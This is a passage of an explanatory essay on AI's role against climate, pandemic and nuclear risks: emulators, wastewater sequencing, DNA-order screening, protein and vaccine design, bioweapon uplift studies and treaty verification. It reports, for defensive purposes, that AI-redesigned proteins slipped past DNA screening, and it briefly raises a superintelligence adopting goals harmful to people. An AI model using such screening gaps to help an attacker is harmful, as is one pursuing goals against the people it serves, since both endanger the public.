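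Researchers usually test an emulator by giving it the sea temperatures of past decades and checking whether it reproduces the observed averages, trends and variability. This is a weak test of how it would behave in a much warmer climate, because the record since 1979 covers only about 1°C of warming. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature also rose together throughout that period, which makes their effects hard to separate. When ACE2's developers changed one without the other, the model's responses were not entirely realistic. NeuralGCM's developers reported that their model does not extrapolate to substantially different climates.

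Researchers can train emulators on physics-based simulations of a warmer world, but the emulators inherit any errors in those simulations. Forecasters can check a weather model against observations within days, but researchers will have to wait decades to check a projection for 2080.

### Warning signs of tipping points

Some parts of the climate may have tipping points, beyond which a gradual change becomes large and hard to reverse. One candidate is the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat north.

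Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. In the simplest model, a system returns to equilibrium at a rate λ while random disturbances of strength σ push it away. The variance of its fluctuations is σ²/2λ, so halving the recovery rate doubles the variance. Measurements taken Δt apart have a correlation of e^(−λΔt), which also rises as recovery slows. Researchers look for both signs of slowing recovery in climate records.

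In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021), Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on many simulated systems, some approaching a tipping point. The network estimated from a system's fluctuations alone whether a transition was coming and what type it would be. It did better than variance or correlation on other simulations and on records of abrupt changes in the ancient climate. But few real cases exist to test it on, and a sudden shock can tip a system without any earlier slowdown.

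Estimating when a system will tip is harder still. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used statistical warning signs to estimate that the Atlantic circulation would collapse between 2025 and 2095. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) varied the assumptions and the data and got dates from 2050 to 8065. More powerful AI could extract more information from the same records, but the records may be too short to give a useful date.

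### From warnings to lower emissions

These tools mostly help with detection, the first link of the defence chain, so their value depends on the other links. In 1970, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr, a storm of comparable strength, killed about 3,400 there in 2007. By then the country had built shelters and trained volunteers to carry warnings to villages, so people could act on a forecast.

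The main response to climate change itself is to stop burning fossil fuels. Narrow AI can help to design batteries, run electricity grids and cut waste in factories. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035, but it saw no momentum that would ensure such use. People would still have to build the equipment, and governments would have to agree on who pays.

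### Emitting more now to build superintelligence

Some people expect far more from superintelligence. In his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he expected AI to make commonplace. The same year, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, favoured going all in on AI data centres because, in Business Insider's words, "we are never going to meet our climate goals anyway". He said he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain the technology.

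The bet on superintelligence is not absurd, because its direct harm to the climate has been fairly small so far. The IEA estimates that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It expects them to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3%. Generating electricity for data centres produced roughly 0.5% of carbon dioxide emissions from burning fuel. If superintelligence made clean energy much cheaper even a few years sooner, it could prevent many times that amount of emissions.

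*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, argues that nobody has good reason to expect superintelligent AI to solve climate change in time. Intelligence has many dimensions, and skill in one, such as fluent language, does not guarantee skill in another, such as scientific creativity. A system with every possible ability might solve any soluble problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and a more limited system might lack the ability this problem needs. Climate change also persists partly because addressing it would require many people and countries to act against their short-term interests, and there may be no solution that is effective, affordable and acceptable to all of them. Finally, a system free enough to find solutions people have missed might also be free to adopt goals that harm people.

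The argument about coordination seems the strongest. The doubts about AI's abilities rest mostly on research up to 2024, and later systems have made much of it out of date. The chapter also suggests that the attempt could cause human extinction through climate change, which is hard to reconcile with data centres' present share of emissions.

Schmidt's reasoning has a different flaw. Each additional tonne of emissions adds to the warming, even after a climate goal has been missed. Further emissions also leave more for a later solution to undo, because much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Clean energy invented in 2050 would stop new emissions but would not remove the carbon dioxide already in the air.

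Physics limits how much intelligence could help remove carbon dioxide from the air. Separating a tonne takes at least about 130 kilowatt-hours by any method. Removing 10 billion tonnes a year, roughly a quarter of current emissions, would therefore need at least 1,300 terawatt-hours, about three times what all data centres used in 2024. Present machines need more than ten times that minimum, so a superintelligence would have a lot of room to improve them, but someone would still have to build and power the plants and store the carbon.

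## Pandemics: detection, screening, vaccines and drugs

Narrow AI is already widely used against infectious disease, mainly to analyze genetic material and design proteins. Ord estimates that engineered pandemics carry far more existential risk than storms or asteroids. The people who design such pandemics may use the same AI tools as the defenders.

### Finding a pathogen nobody is looking for

Most tests for infection look for one particular pathogen. A PCR test, for example, copies a chosen stretch of genetic material and comes back positive only if the sample contains that stretch. Metagenomic sequencing works without a chosen target because it breaks all the DNA and RNA in a sample into short fragments and reads each one, as Grimm explains in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*. Researchers can then study the *reads* that match no known pathogen for signs of a new threat.

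The sample can come from a sewer or a patient. Wastewater covers a whole city, but nearly all of its genetic material comes from gut and sewer bacteria. A patient's sample covers only one person but contains far more of whatever is making that person ill. The laboratory method described in the NHS's *Respiratory Metagenomics Network Hub* first removes the patient's own genetic material and gives preliminary results in under six hours.

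Matching sequencing reads against a database finds known viruses and needs no AI. Three other methods can find new or altered ones. The first looks for signs of engineering. An engineered genome may join material from different sources, so software can look for single reads in which one part matches a known virus and the rest does not belong there. In US sewage, this method has already detected fragments of harmless laboratory tools derived from HIV. The second looks for sequences that become more common week after week, as those of any spreading pathogen must. The third learns what sewage normally contains and flags anything unusual.

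Machine learning is well suited to searching genetic sequences for new pathogens. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs (letters of genetic code) from human wastewater. It works like a language model, but with genetic sequences instead of text, and it did well on tests of pathogen detection. Nobody has yet shown that such a model can reliably spot a new virus in a real outbreak.

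General-purpose AI has a role too. SecureBio (2026), a US non-profit that runs one of the largest wastewater sequencing efforts, found that flagged reads could soon overwhelm its human reviewers. It now gives the reads to frontier language models, along with background data, a search tool and clear criteria. The models handle the clear-cut cases, which has reduced the human workload by about 80%. They answer one narrow question within a fixed procedure, so the system benefits from their general abilities without giving them much autonomy.

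### How many people are infected before the alarm

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, worked out how much sequencing an early warning would take. They combined data from four wastewater studies with estimates of how many people had each of 11 viruses at the time. From this they estimated the fraction of sequencing reads that would come from a virus if 1% of the population caught it in a week. For SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, the fraction ranged from about one read in 4 million to one in 2.6 billion, depending on the study.

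A laboratory that produces *n* reads a week should have collected about *n* × *b* × *c* reads of the virus, where *b* is that fraction and *c* is the percentage of people infected so far. Grimm and colleagues count the virus as detected once this total reaches a threshold, such as 100 reads. With the most favourable value of *b*, 430 million reads a week are enough to reach that threshold by the time 1% of people have caught the virus. Detecting it by the time 0.01% have caught it takes 100 times as many reads a week.

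The table applies their results to a city of one million people served by one treatment plant. The 1% alarm then comes after 10,000 infections, and the 0.01% alarm after 100.

| Wastewater study used | Reads a week for an alarm at 10,000 infections | Yearly cost, alarm at 10,000 | Yearly cost, alarm at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crits-Christoph and colleagues, California | 430 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
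| Rothman and colleagues, California | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Spurbeck and colleagues, Ohio | 260 billion | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

The rows differ enormously, even though all three studies looked for the same virus. Grimm and colleagues suspect that differences in the sewers and in how each laboratory prepared its samples explain the gap. Better chemistry may therefore improve detection more than better software.

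Laboratories can also use probes that pull out the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing. The probes cut the estimated cost of the earlier alarm from $1.98 million to $69,100 in one California study, and from $7.87 million to $287,000 in the other. But they only catch viruses that resemble the chosen ones, and they may make the system less sensitive to anything unexpected.

How much time the earlier alarm gains depends on how fast the virus spreads. Going from 100 infections to 10,000 takes between six and seven doublings. If infections double every three days, as they did in some places early in the Covid-19 pandemic, that is about 20 days. If they double once a month, it is more than six months. Deep sequencing therefore helps most against a slow infection that causes no symptoms at first, such as a virus that spreads like HIV but somewhat faster. Doctors would soon notice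 a fast-spreading disease with obvious symptoms anyway.

*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a model of a deployed military population. Continuous environmental sampling detected outbreaks sooner than wearable sensors, and both were faster than waiting for people to report symptoms. The advantage shrank when the disease spread quickly or when few infected people were asymptomatic.

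These figures leave out the time between taking a sample and getting a result. SecureBio's fastest detection so far took seven days. If infections doubled every three days, they would grow fivefold in that time, so the alarm set for 100 infections would reach health officials when there were about 500. SecureBio thinks it can cut the delay to five days, and eventually to three with heavy investment.

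Influenza is harder to find because infected people shed less of it into sewage. SecureBio's detection group, then called the NAO, estimated that it would need three runs a week on a very large sequencing machine to flag a virus like influenza A before about 2% of people had caught it. It received a $3 million grant to do this for a year. Once 2% of a city has been infected, isolating cases will not stop the outbreak, but the warning would still let people start work on a vaccine and put on masks weeks or months earlier.

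### Surveillance in 2025 and 2026

The largest public wastewater dataset comes from CASPER, a US network that includes SecureBio. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples the network collected at 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. By March 2026 the network had found measles 21 times, including once from what appeared to be a single case among more than a million people. SecureBio says nobody knows how many cases the network missed, so these detections don't yet show what share of cases it catches. Lungfish (2026), another US sequencing project, reports finding measles in the wastewater of two states before health authorities had heard of any cases there.

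Britain has concentrated on patients. On 30 January 2025, the UK Health Security Agency launched mSCAPE, a pilot that pools sequencing data from hospitals to look for outbreaks. The hospitals use the same data to choose treatments, so the programme is useful even in years without a new pathogen. In the UK government's *UK to create world first early warning system for pandemics*, ministers promised to expand the hospital network from 10 sites to as many as 30. Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust, which leads the work, was buying equipment for 30 sites in the winter of 2025–26, according to contract notices for its *Respiratory Metagenomics Expansion Programme* (2025). *DNA sequencing for microbial surveillance in cystic fibrosis airways* gives 2028/2029 as the target date.

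Travellers carry new pathogens between continents, so aircraft wastewater may be a better place to look for them than city sewers. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) describes a study by SecureBio, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the company Ginkgo. In preliminary results, human viruses made up a much larger share of the sequencing reads in aircraft wastewater than in municipal wastewater.

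Lack of money and limited access to samples hold these programmes back more than analysis does. IFP, a US think tank, lists funding and sample access as requirements for sequencing at scale. The Center for Health Security's *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (2026) calls for a national strategy, steady funding and systems that can exchange data. A more intelligent system could get more information from each sample, but someone would still have to persuade treatment plants to provide the samples.

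### Checking orders for DNA

Biologists usually order long stretches of DNA from companies that make them. Many of these companies check both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of genes from dangerous pathogens and genes for toxins. If it finds a close match, staff decide whether the match matters and ask how the customer plans to use the DNA. In much of the world this screening is voluntary, and some companies do little of it.

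Protein-design software exposed a weakness in the comparison step. A redesigned protein might keep its function even though its sequence is too different from the original to trigger a match. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested screening software on such sequences, and thousands got through. They worked with four DNA companies on a fix before publishing. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a web page by one of the researchers, the updated software is much better at catching altered sequences.

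Both the problem and the fix came from specialised tools. This is evidence that narrow AI can repair some of the damage that narrow AI makes possible, provided that defenders find the gap first and companies cooperate. It also shows that a system with a predictable scope can still be unsafe, because a person can use a model that only designs proteins to design a harmful protein.

Screening has other limits that no patch can remove. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the next challenge was to predict which entirely new proteins would be dangerous, since a database cannot contain something that nobody has made. Benchtop machines also let laboratories make DNA without ordering it. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), a 2023 US executive order encouraged the makers of these machines to screen their buyers. President Trump revoked that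 order in January 2025.

### Designing antibodies, antivirals and antigens

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Structure-prediction models such as AlphaFold predict the position of each atom from the amino acid sequence and estimate how reliable each part of the prediction is. If a new virus appears, such a model can suggest the shapes of its surface proteins within hours, before anyone has measured them.

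Design models work in the opposite direction. A user of RFdiffusion, for example, supplies a target's structure and marks where a new protein should attach. The model begins with randomly placed pieces of protein and adjusts them step by step until they form a plausible backbone. A second network chooses an amino acid sequence that should fold into this backbone, and a structure-prediction model checks the result. The new proteins need not resemble natural ones. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) gives the example of esmGFP, an AI-designed protein that differs greatly from natural fluorescent proteins but still glows.

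Protein design has advanced quickly in laboratory tests. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023), Watson and colleagues tested 95 designs from their new method against each of five targets, including an influenza protein. About 19% attached to their target, roughly a hundred times the rate of the group's earlier method. Antibodies are harder to design because they bind through flexible loops. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), the company Chai Discovery reported its own tests of up to 20 antibody designs for each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs worked, and half of the targets had at least one working design.

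A drug has to attach to its target, but it also has to neutralise the virus, last long enough in the body and cause no serious harm. A model that predicts shapes gives little information about the last three. The COVID Moonshot, an open project to find an antiviral, shows how much work the later steps involve. Volunteers and researchers proposed more than 18,000 compounds, and the project used machine learning to help choose among them and plan how to make them. Chemists made more than 2,400. When the project published in *Science* in 2023, it had a promising lead but no approved drug.

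The main problem in vaccine design is the *antigen*, the piece of the pathogen that the immune system learns to recognise. In 2022, South Korea approved SKYCovione, a Covid-19 vaccine built on a computer-designed protein particle. Its designers used software that was based mostly on physics and predated the current generation of AI models.

### Does this need general AI?

All of these tools are narrow, and somebody has to choose among them and connect them. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (*Nature*, 2025), Swanson and colleagues tested whether general-purpose AI could do that job. They wanted nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, that would bind to recent variants of the virus that had changed enough to escape older nanobodies.

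The agents were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, each given different instructions. One acted as the principal investigator and others as specialists, including an immunologist and a critic who looked for mistakes. They met by exchanging text. A human researcher set the agenda and gave occasional advice, but wrote only about 1% of the words.

The agents decided to modify four existing nanobodies and chose three specialised tools for the work. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, suggested changes that looked natural. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each altered nanobody would attach to the virus, and Rosetta, a physics-based program, estimated how tightly it would bind. The agents wrote code that combined the three results into one score, kept the best candidates and repeated the process, adding one change each round.

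Human scientists then made and tested 92 of the designs. More than 90% were soluble proteins that the laboratory could work with. Two bound better to a recent variant while still binding strongly to the original virus. The tests measured binding, so they do not show that either nanobody would protect a patient.

This is good evidence that general-purpose agents are helpful, but much weaker evidence that they are necessary. The study had no comparison group of human experts with the same tools, and a computational biologist could have built a similar pipeline. The agents replaced scarce expertise, which would matter in a pandemic, when many laboratories need it at once. The model they used is far below superintelligence, and far below the best models of late 2026. The study therefore fits neither extreme as well as it fits the looser position described earlier, in which people use general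 systems but keep them under control.

A newer case is more promising but harder to interpret. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported in "Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system" that Anthropic credited its general-purpose model with helping to make a biological discovery. According to "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?" in *The New York Times*, a research group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the case cannot show that a general model makes such discoveries unaided. It could still show that the model is a useful collaborator, but to judge that, readers would need to know what the researchers had worked out before they consulted it.

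### From a design to an authorised vaccine

Design took up little of the time needed to develop and authorise Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence appeared.

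| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | What AI might shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January | 2 | Little for a familiar kind of virus, more for an unfamiliar one |
| First batch, safety checks, first volunteer | 13 January – 16 March | 63 | Planning and quality control |
| Early trials and preparation for the large trial | 16 March – 27 July | 133 | Choice of dose, paperwork |
| Large trial, up to the first result | 27 July – 16 November | 112 | Choice of trial sites |
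| Further safety data and review | 16 November – 18 December | 32 | Analysis and checking of documents |

Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. But the design was that quick because years of research into related coronaviruses had shown scientists which protein to use and how to hold it in the right shape. If the next virus belongs to a family that few people have studied, structure prediction and protein design could replace months of work.

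The large trial was slow because its organisers had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus, and more intelligence would not have made that happen sooner. About 30,000 people took part, half of whom received a placebo. They had two injections 28 days apart, and the researchers counted only infections that began at least 14 days after the second, so no volunteer could contribute to the main result for the first six weeks. The first analysis came when 95 people had fallen ill, 90 of them in the placebo group.

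The *100 Days Mission*, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. That is about 240 days faster than Moderna's timeline. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which leads the vaccine work, hopes to save most of that time by preparing in advance. Scientists would develop and test prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses, so that they only had to swap in a new antigen. Trial sites and factories would be ready, and regulators would agree beforehand to base first authorisation on immune responses, with proof of efficacy to follow.

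AI can help with several of these preparations. Narrow models can propose antigens for each virus family, and general-purpose models can draft trial protocols and check data. However, someone has to pay for factories kept idle between pandemics, and a regulator has to accept the risk of acting on less evidence.

A superintelligence might go further and predict how the human body would respond to a vaccine so accurately that trials could be much smaller. Regulators would want proof that such predictions were reliable, which they could get before a pandemic by comparing them with the results of ordinary vaccine trials. This seems the strongest case for advanced AI in vaccine development, since it addresses the stages that took longest. But it may not require a general system, because a model trained only on immunology might do the same if enough data existed.

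### AI in the hands of an attacker

The evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons is mixed. Language models do very well on written tests. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), which consists of practical questions about laboratory work, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They attempted harmless, hands-on laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Half could use both language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, which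 is no meaningful difference.

The models may still have helped. Their users did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further before failing. The researchers estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a slight hindrance or a large benefit. Too few people finished in either group for the trial to detect a modest effect on the overall result. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one with newer models.

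Novices may not be the main concern. In its "System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5" (June 2026), Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, which calls for some caution, but it had no commercial reason to publish the finding of uplift. That finding is compatible with the trial, because a trained team can act on advice that a beginner cannot.

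Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, are pessimistic about a race between defensive and offensive uses of AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they argue that some weapons, including biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while defenders have to notice it, design and test a vaccine, make billions of doses and persuade people to take them.

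People on both sides can cite this asymmetry. Barnett and Scher see it as a reason to restrict AI systems that would help attackers. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would counter new bioweapons, and if defence is inherently harder than attack, defenders may need a large advantage in intelligence to keep up. But they would need that advantage before attackers got systems nearly as good. Most of the defenders' extra work is also in testing, manufacture and persuasion, where intelligence helps least.

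### Air filters and respirators

The asymmetry is much weaker for defences such as cleaner indoor air, which work even against unidentified pathogens. An attacker gains little by altering a virus's proteins if a filter removes the virus anyway.

The Wells–Riley equation, a standard model of indoor infection, gives the chance of infection as 1 − e^(−*D*), where *D* is the expected dose, which is inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. If a meeting in a stuffy room carries a 20% chance of infection, four times as much clean air would reduce the chance to about 5%. If every infected person would otherwise infect three others, cutting all transmission by three-quarters would bring that number below one, and the outbreak would shrink. In reality filters would achieve less, because the equation assumes evenly mixed air and people also infect each other at close range and at home.

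Respirators cover some of that gap. US workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted half-face respirator reduces exposure tenfold. Reusable rubber ones last for years with new filters, so a government could stockpile them at modest cost. For existential risk, the most important people to equip are probably those who supply food, water and electricity, since a pandemic that stopped them from working could kill many people it never infected. AI could help to find cheaper filter materials or plan who gets equipment first, but the products already exist. In early 2020 many hospitals ran short of masks, which had existed for decades, because too few had been stockpiled.

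## Verifying arms-control agreements

The main protection against nuclear war is restraint, and governments are more willing to limit their weapons if they can check that their rivals are doing the same. This verification is a form of detection, the first link of the defence chain, and it has to work even when those rivals may be hiding something.

Inspectors have to establish that a state's weapons and materials match what it has declared, and that it is hiding no others. They also have to detect violations early enough for other governments to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, aims to detect missing weapons-usable uranium within about a month, because a state could build a bomb from it in weeks.

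### Telling a nuclear test from an earthquake

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, but its monitoring network already operates. The network has 307 certified facilities, which record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) says that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

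The stations send their recordings to Vienna, where software groups signals from different places into events and analysts check the result. Analysts had to add about 20% of the events on their list by hand because the software had missed them, according to *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (2023). In 2025 the member states' technical group approved a replacement called NET-VISA as the starting point for the analysts' review, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). NET-VISA uses Bayesian statistics to find the set of events that best explains the signals from the whole network. An early version could cut missed events by 60%, according to NDTV's *New Software Being Used to Detect Nuclear Tests*.

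Someone then has to work out what caused each event. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, and the two produce different patterns of waves. A team from the Australian National University and Los Alamos built a statistical model on this physical difference. On a set of known US tests it was 99% accurate, up from 82%, according to the Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?*

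Neural networks instead learn the difference from recordings. Kharita, Denolle and Hutko (2025), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, sorted recordings into earthquakes, explosions, surface events such as landslides, and noise. Their best networks were right more than 92% of the time, compared with 89% for the best older method. *Global nuclear blast discrimination using a convolutional neural network* reports that a network found over 95% of the signals in its validation set. Weak recordings worsened its performance, so the researchers left them out of the training data. This is a serious limitation because a secret test would probably produce a weak signal.

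High accuracy can also be misleading when one kind of event is rare. The training set in *Machine Learning Methods to Catalog Nuclear Sources From Diverse, Widely Distributed Sensors* contained 149,326 earthquake recordings and 3,523 from nuclear explosions. A program that labeled every recording an earthquake would be 97.7% accurate but detect no explosions.

### Why most alarms would be false

Real tests are far rarer than that. The network's reviewed bulletin lists between 34,000 and 39,000 events in a typical year, according to Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*. Suppose that one of 36,000 events is a secret test, and that a classifier catches 99% of tests and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It will probably flag the test, but it will also flag about 360 harmless events. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore

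0.99 / (0.99 + 360) ≈ 0.3%.

To make an alarm as likely to be true as false, the developers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 36,000.

Analysts can avoid much of this problem by using other information first. An earthquake 100 kilometres down cannot be a nuclear test, because nobody can drill that deep. If depth and location leave only 500 plausible events, the same classifier will flag about five harmless ones, and the chance that an alarm is real rises to about one in six. Investigators could look closely at six cases a year. An analyst in Vienna can therefore manage with less accuracy than a Livermore researcher may want from automatic screening. *Nuclear Explosion Monitoring with Machine Learning* reports that the Livermore team judged its own classifier too inaccurate for millions of recordings a day, since missing a real test would be unacceptable.

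### Hiding a test

A state can make an explosion look smaller by setting it off in a large underground chamber, a method called *decoupling*. In a US experiment in 1966, a cavity in salt weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. Digging such a chamber secretly is hard, and radioactive gas may still leak out.

A state might also try to hide a test behind an earthquake. The US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that this would not work well. *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes* (Carmichael, 2025) checked that conclusion with sensitive detectors and found that background earthquakes substantially reduce the chance of detecting an explosion at a test site (Seismological Society of America, *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?*). A state would still have to fire at the right moment, which it cannot plan far ahead.

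A current dispute shows how little the network's data can prove about very small events. In February 2026, a US official accused China of conducting a decoupled test of about magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denies it. The ten tests documented at Lop Nur in the 1990s had magnitudes of at least 4.9, so the ground motion in 2020 was at least 140 times smaller. Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two tiny events 12 seconds apart, but said that nobody could confidently identify their cause from those data alone. Satellite images did not settle the matter either, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

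Better software might extract a little more information from the recordings. Inspectors on the ground could look for radioactive gas and signs of digging, but the treaty allows such inspections only once it is in force. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), a speech to the Conference on Disarmament, Floyd said that the sensor network "was never meant to stand alone" and that existing technology could improve it, at a cost.

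### Looking for hidden weapons from space

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes keeping the limits and checking them mainly by satellite. Analysts would use ordinary photographs along with radar images, which satellites can take at night and through cloud. Software can compare the radar signals from two passes to detect vehicle tracks and other small changes in the ground. It can also count aircraft and identify where analysts should point a sharper camera.

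Some violations are easy to see from orbit. Workers dug out about 1,100 cubic metres of earth to build one US Minuteman silo. In 2021, several independent groups of analysts found hundreds of new Chinese silos in commercial satellite images within two months. Moving warheads or loading missiles is harder to catch, so Morić and Korda want governments to expose their weapons to satellites on request.

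| What inspectors need to know | Proposed remote check | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a silo contains a missile | The host opens the silo as a satellite passes | Put an inflatable missile or a false cover inside |
| How many bombers are at a base | Software counts them in radar images, and a sharper camera reads codes painted on them | Paint the same code on two aircraft |
| How many warheads a missile carries | The host removes the nose cover and exposes them | Add more after the satellite has passed |
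| Whether warheads have left storage | Radar reveals tracks in sand, or displaced chains, on the access roads | Move a few during declared maintenance |

Nobody can properly measure the error rate of a search for hidden sites, because the complete list is secret. Developers can test their software on known sites, but a state hiding a new site will avoid making it look like the old ones. Software that divided a country into a million squares and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would also give analysts 1,000 false leads to check.

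### What inspectors could do that satellites cannot

The hardest violation to see from space is *uploading*, which means putting more warheads on missiles that already have room for them. Morić and Korda warn that the United States and Russia could each double their deployed warheads this way within a few years, without building new silos.

New START's inspectors used random checks to detect uploading, the placing of extra warheads on missiles. On ten of the 18 visits they could make each year, they could choose one missile and count its warheads. If a state had overloaded a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of finding at least one, rising to 88% over two years. If it had overloaded only 1%, the chance would be about 10% a year. The inspections were therefore good at deterring large violations but poor at finding small ones. Remote checks disturb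 a base less, so inspectors could make more of them. Fifty a year would have a 39% chance of catching a state that had overloaded 1% of its missiles, provided the state had no time to remove the extra warheads first.

Critics doubt that satellites can replace inspectors. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) argued that each side could still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers fairly confidently, but confidence about warheads would fade without visits and data exchanges. FDD (2026), a US think tank critical of the treaty, noted that the State Department was "unable to make a determination" on Russia's compliance after Russia stopped sharing data. Morić and Korda reply that in January 2025 US officials could still say "with high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. Both statements can be true, because officials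 could rule out a large violation without being able to certify that Russia was obeying every limit.

Morić and Korda accept that remote checks would initially be less likely to catch cheating, and that satellites could not tell a real warhead from a decoy. More fundamentally, most of their checks depend on the inspected country's cooperation. Russia would still have to agree to open a silo for a satellite, though it might find that easier than letting Americans onto its bases.

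### Iran and the limits of analysis

Better analysis helped the test-ban network because its sensors produced more data than the old software could interpret well. In Iran, however, the IAEA lacks measurements to analyze. The agency withdrew its inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. At the time, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

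Satellite images later showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), a Reuters story. The IAEA still could not verify how much was there. As pure metal, the whole stockpile would fill about 23 litres. Iran's containers take up much more room, but a few lorries could carry them, and satellite images would not show what the lorries held.

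blue News' *IAEA* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the IAEA could not tell whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, and that Iran had recently let it inspect only one of 22 facilities. The agency later said it could not rule out the diversion of declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

An inspector with access would weigh the uranium containers, measure their radiation and check the seals. AI can speed up the review of surveillance footage, but only where there are cameras. More advanced AI might help find the fourth enrichment plant that Iran declared in 2025, whose exact location the IAEA did not know. A superintelligence might also combine purchases, communications and satellite images to make a better guess about where the uranium went. An intelligence agency would value that guess, but other governments would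 have reason to doubt it until someone measured the uranium.

### Proving that a warhead is genuine

A state that has promised to dismantle its warheads could hand over fakes and keep the real ones. Inspectors could expose a fake by looking inside, but they would then learn how to build a real one. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) reports that fear of such leaks had prevented any practical use of warhead authentication for more than fifty years. A workable method has to accept real warheads, reject fakes and reveal nothing else.

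The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak adapted an idea from cryptography, the *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a claim is true without revealing why. It compares a warhead with a reference warhead already accepted as genuine:

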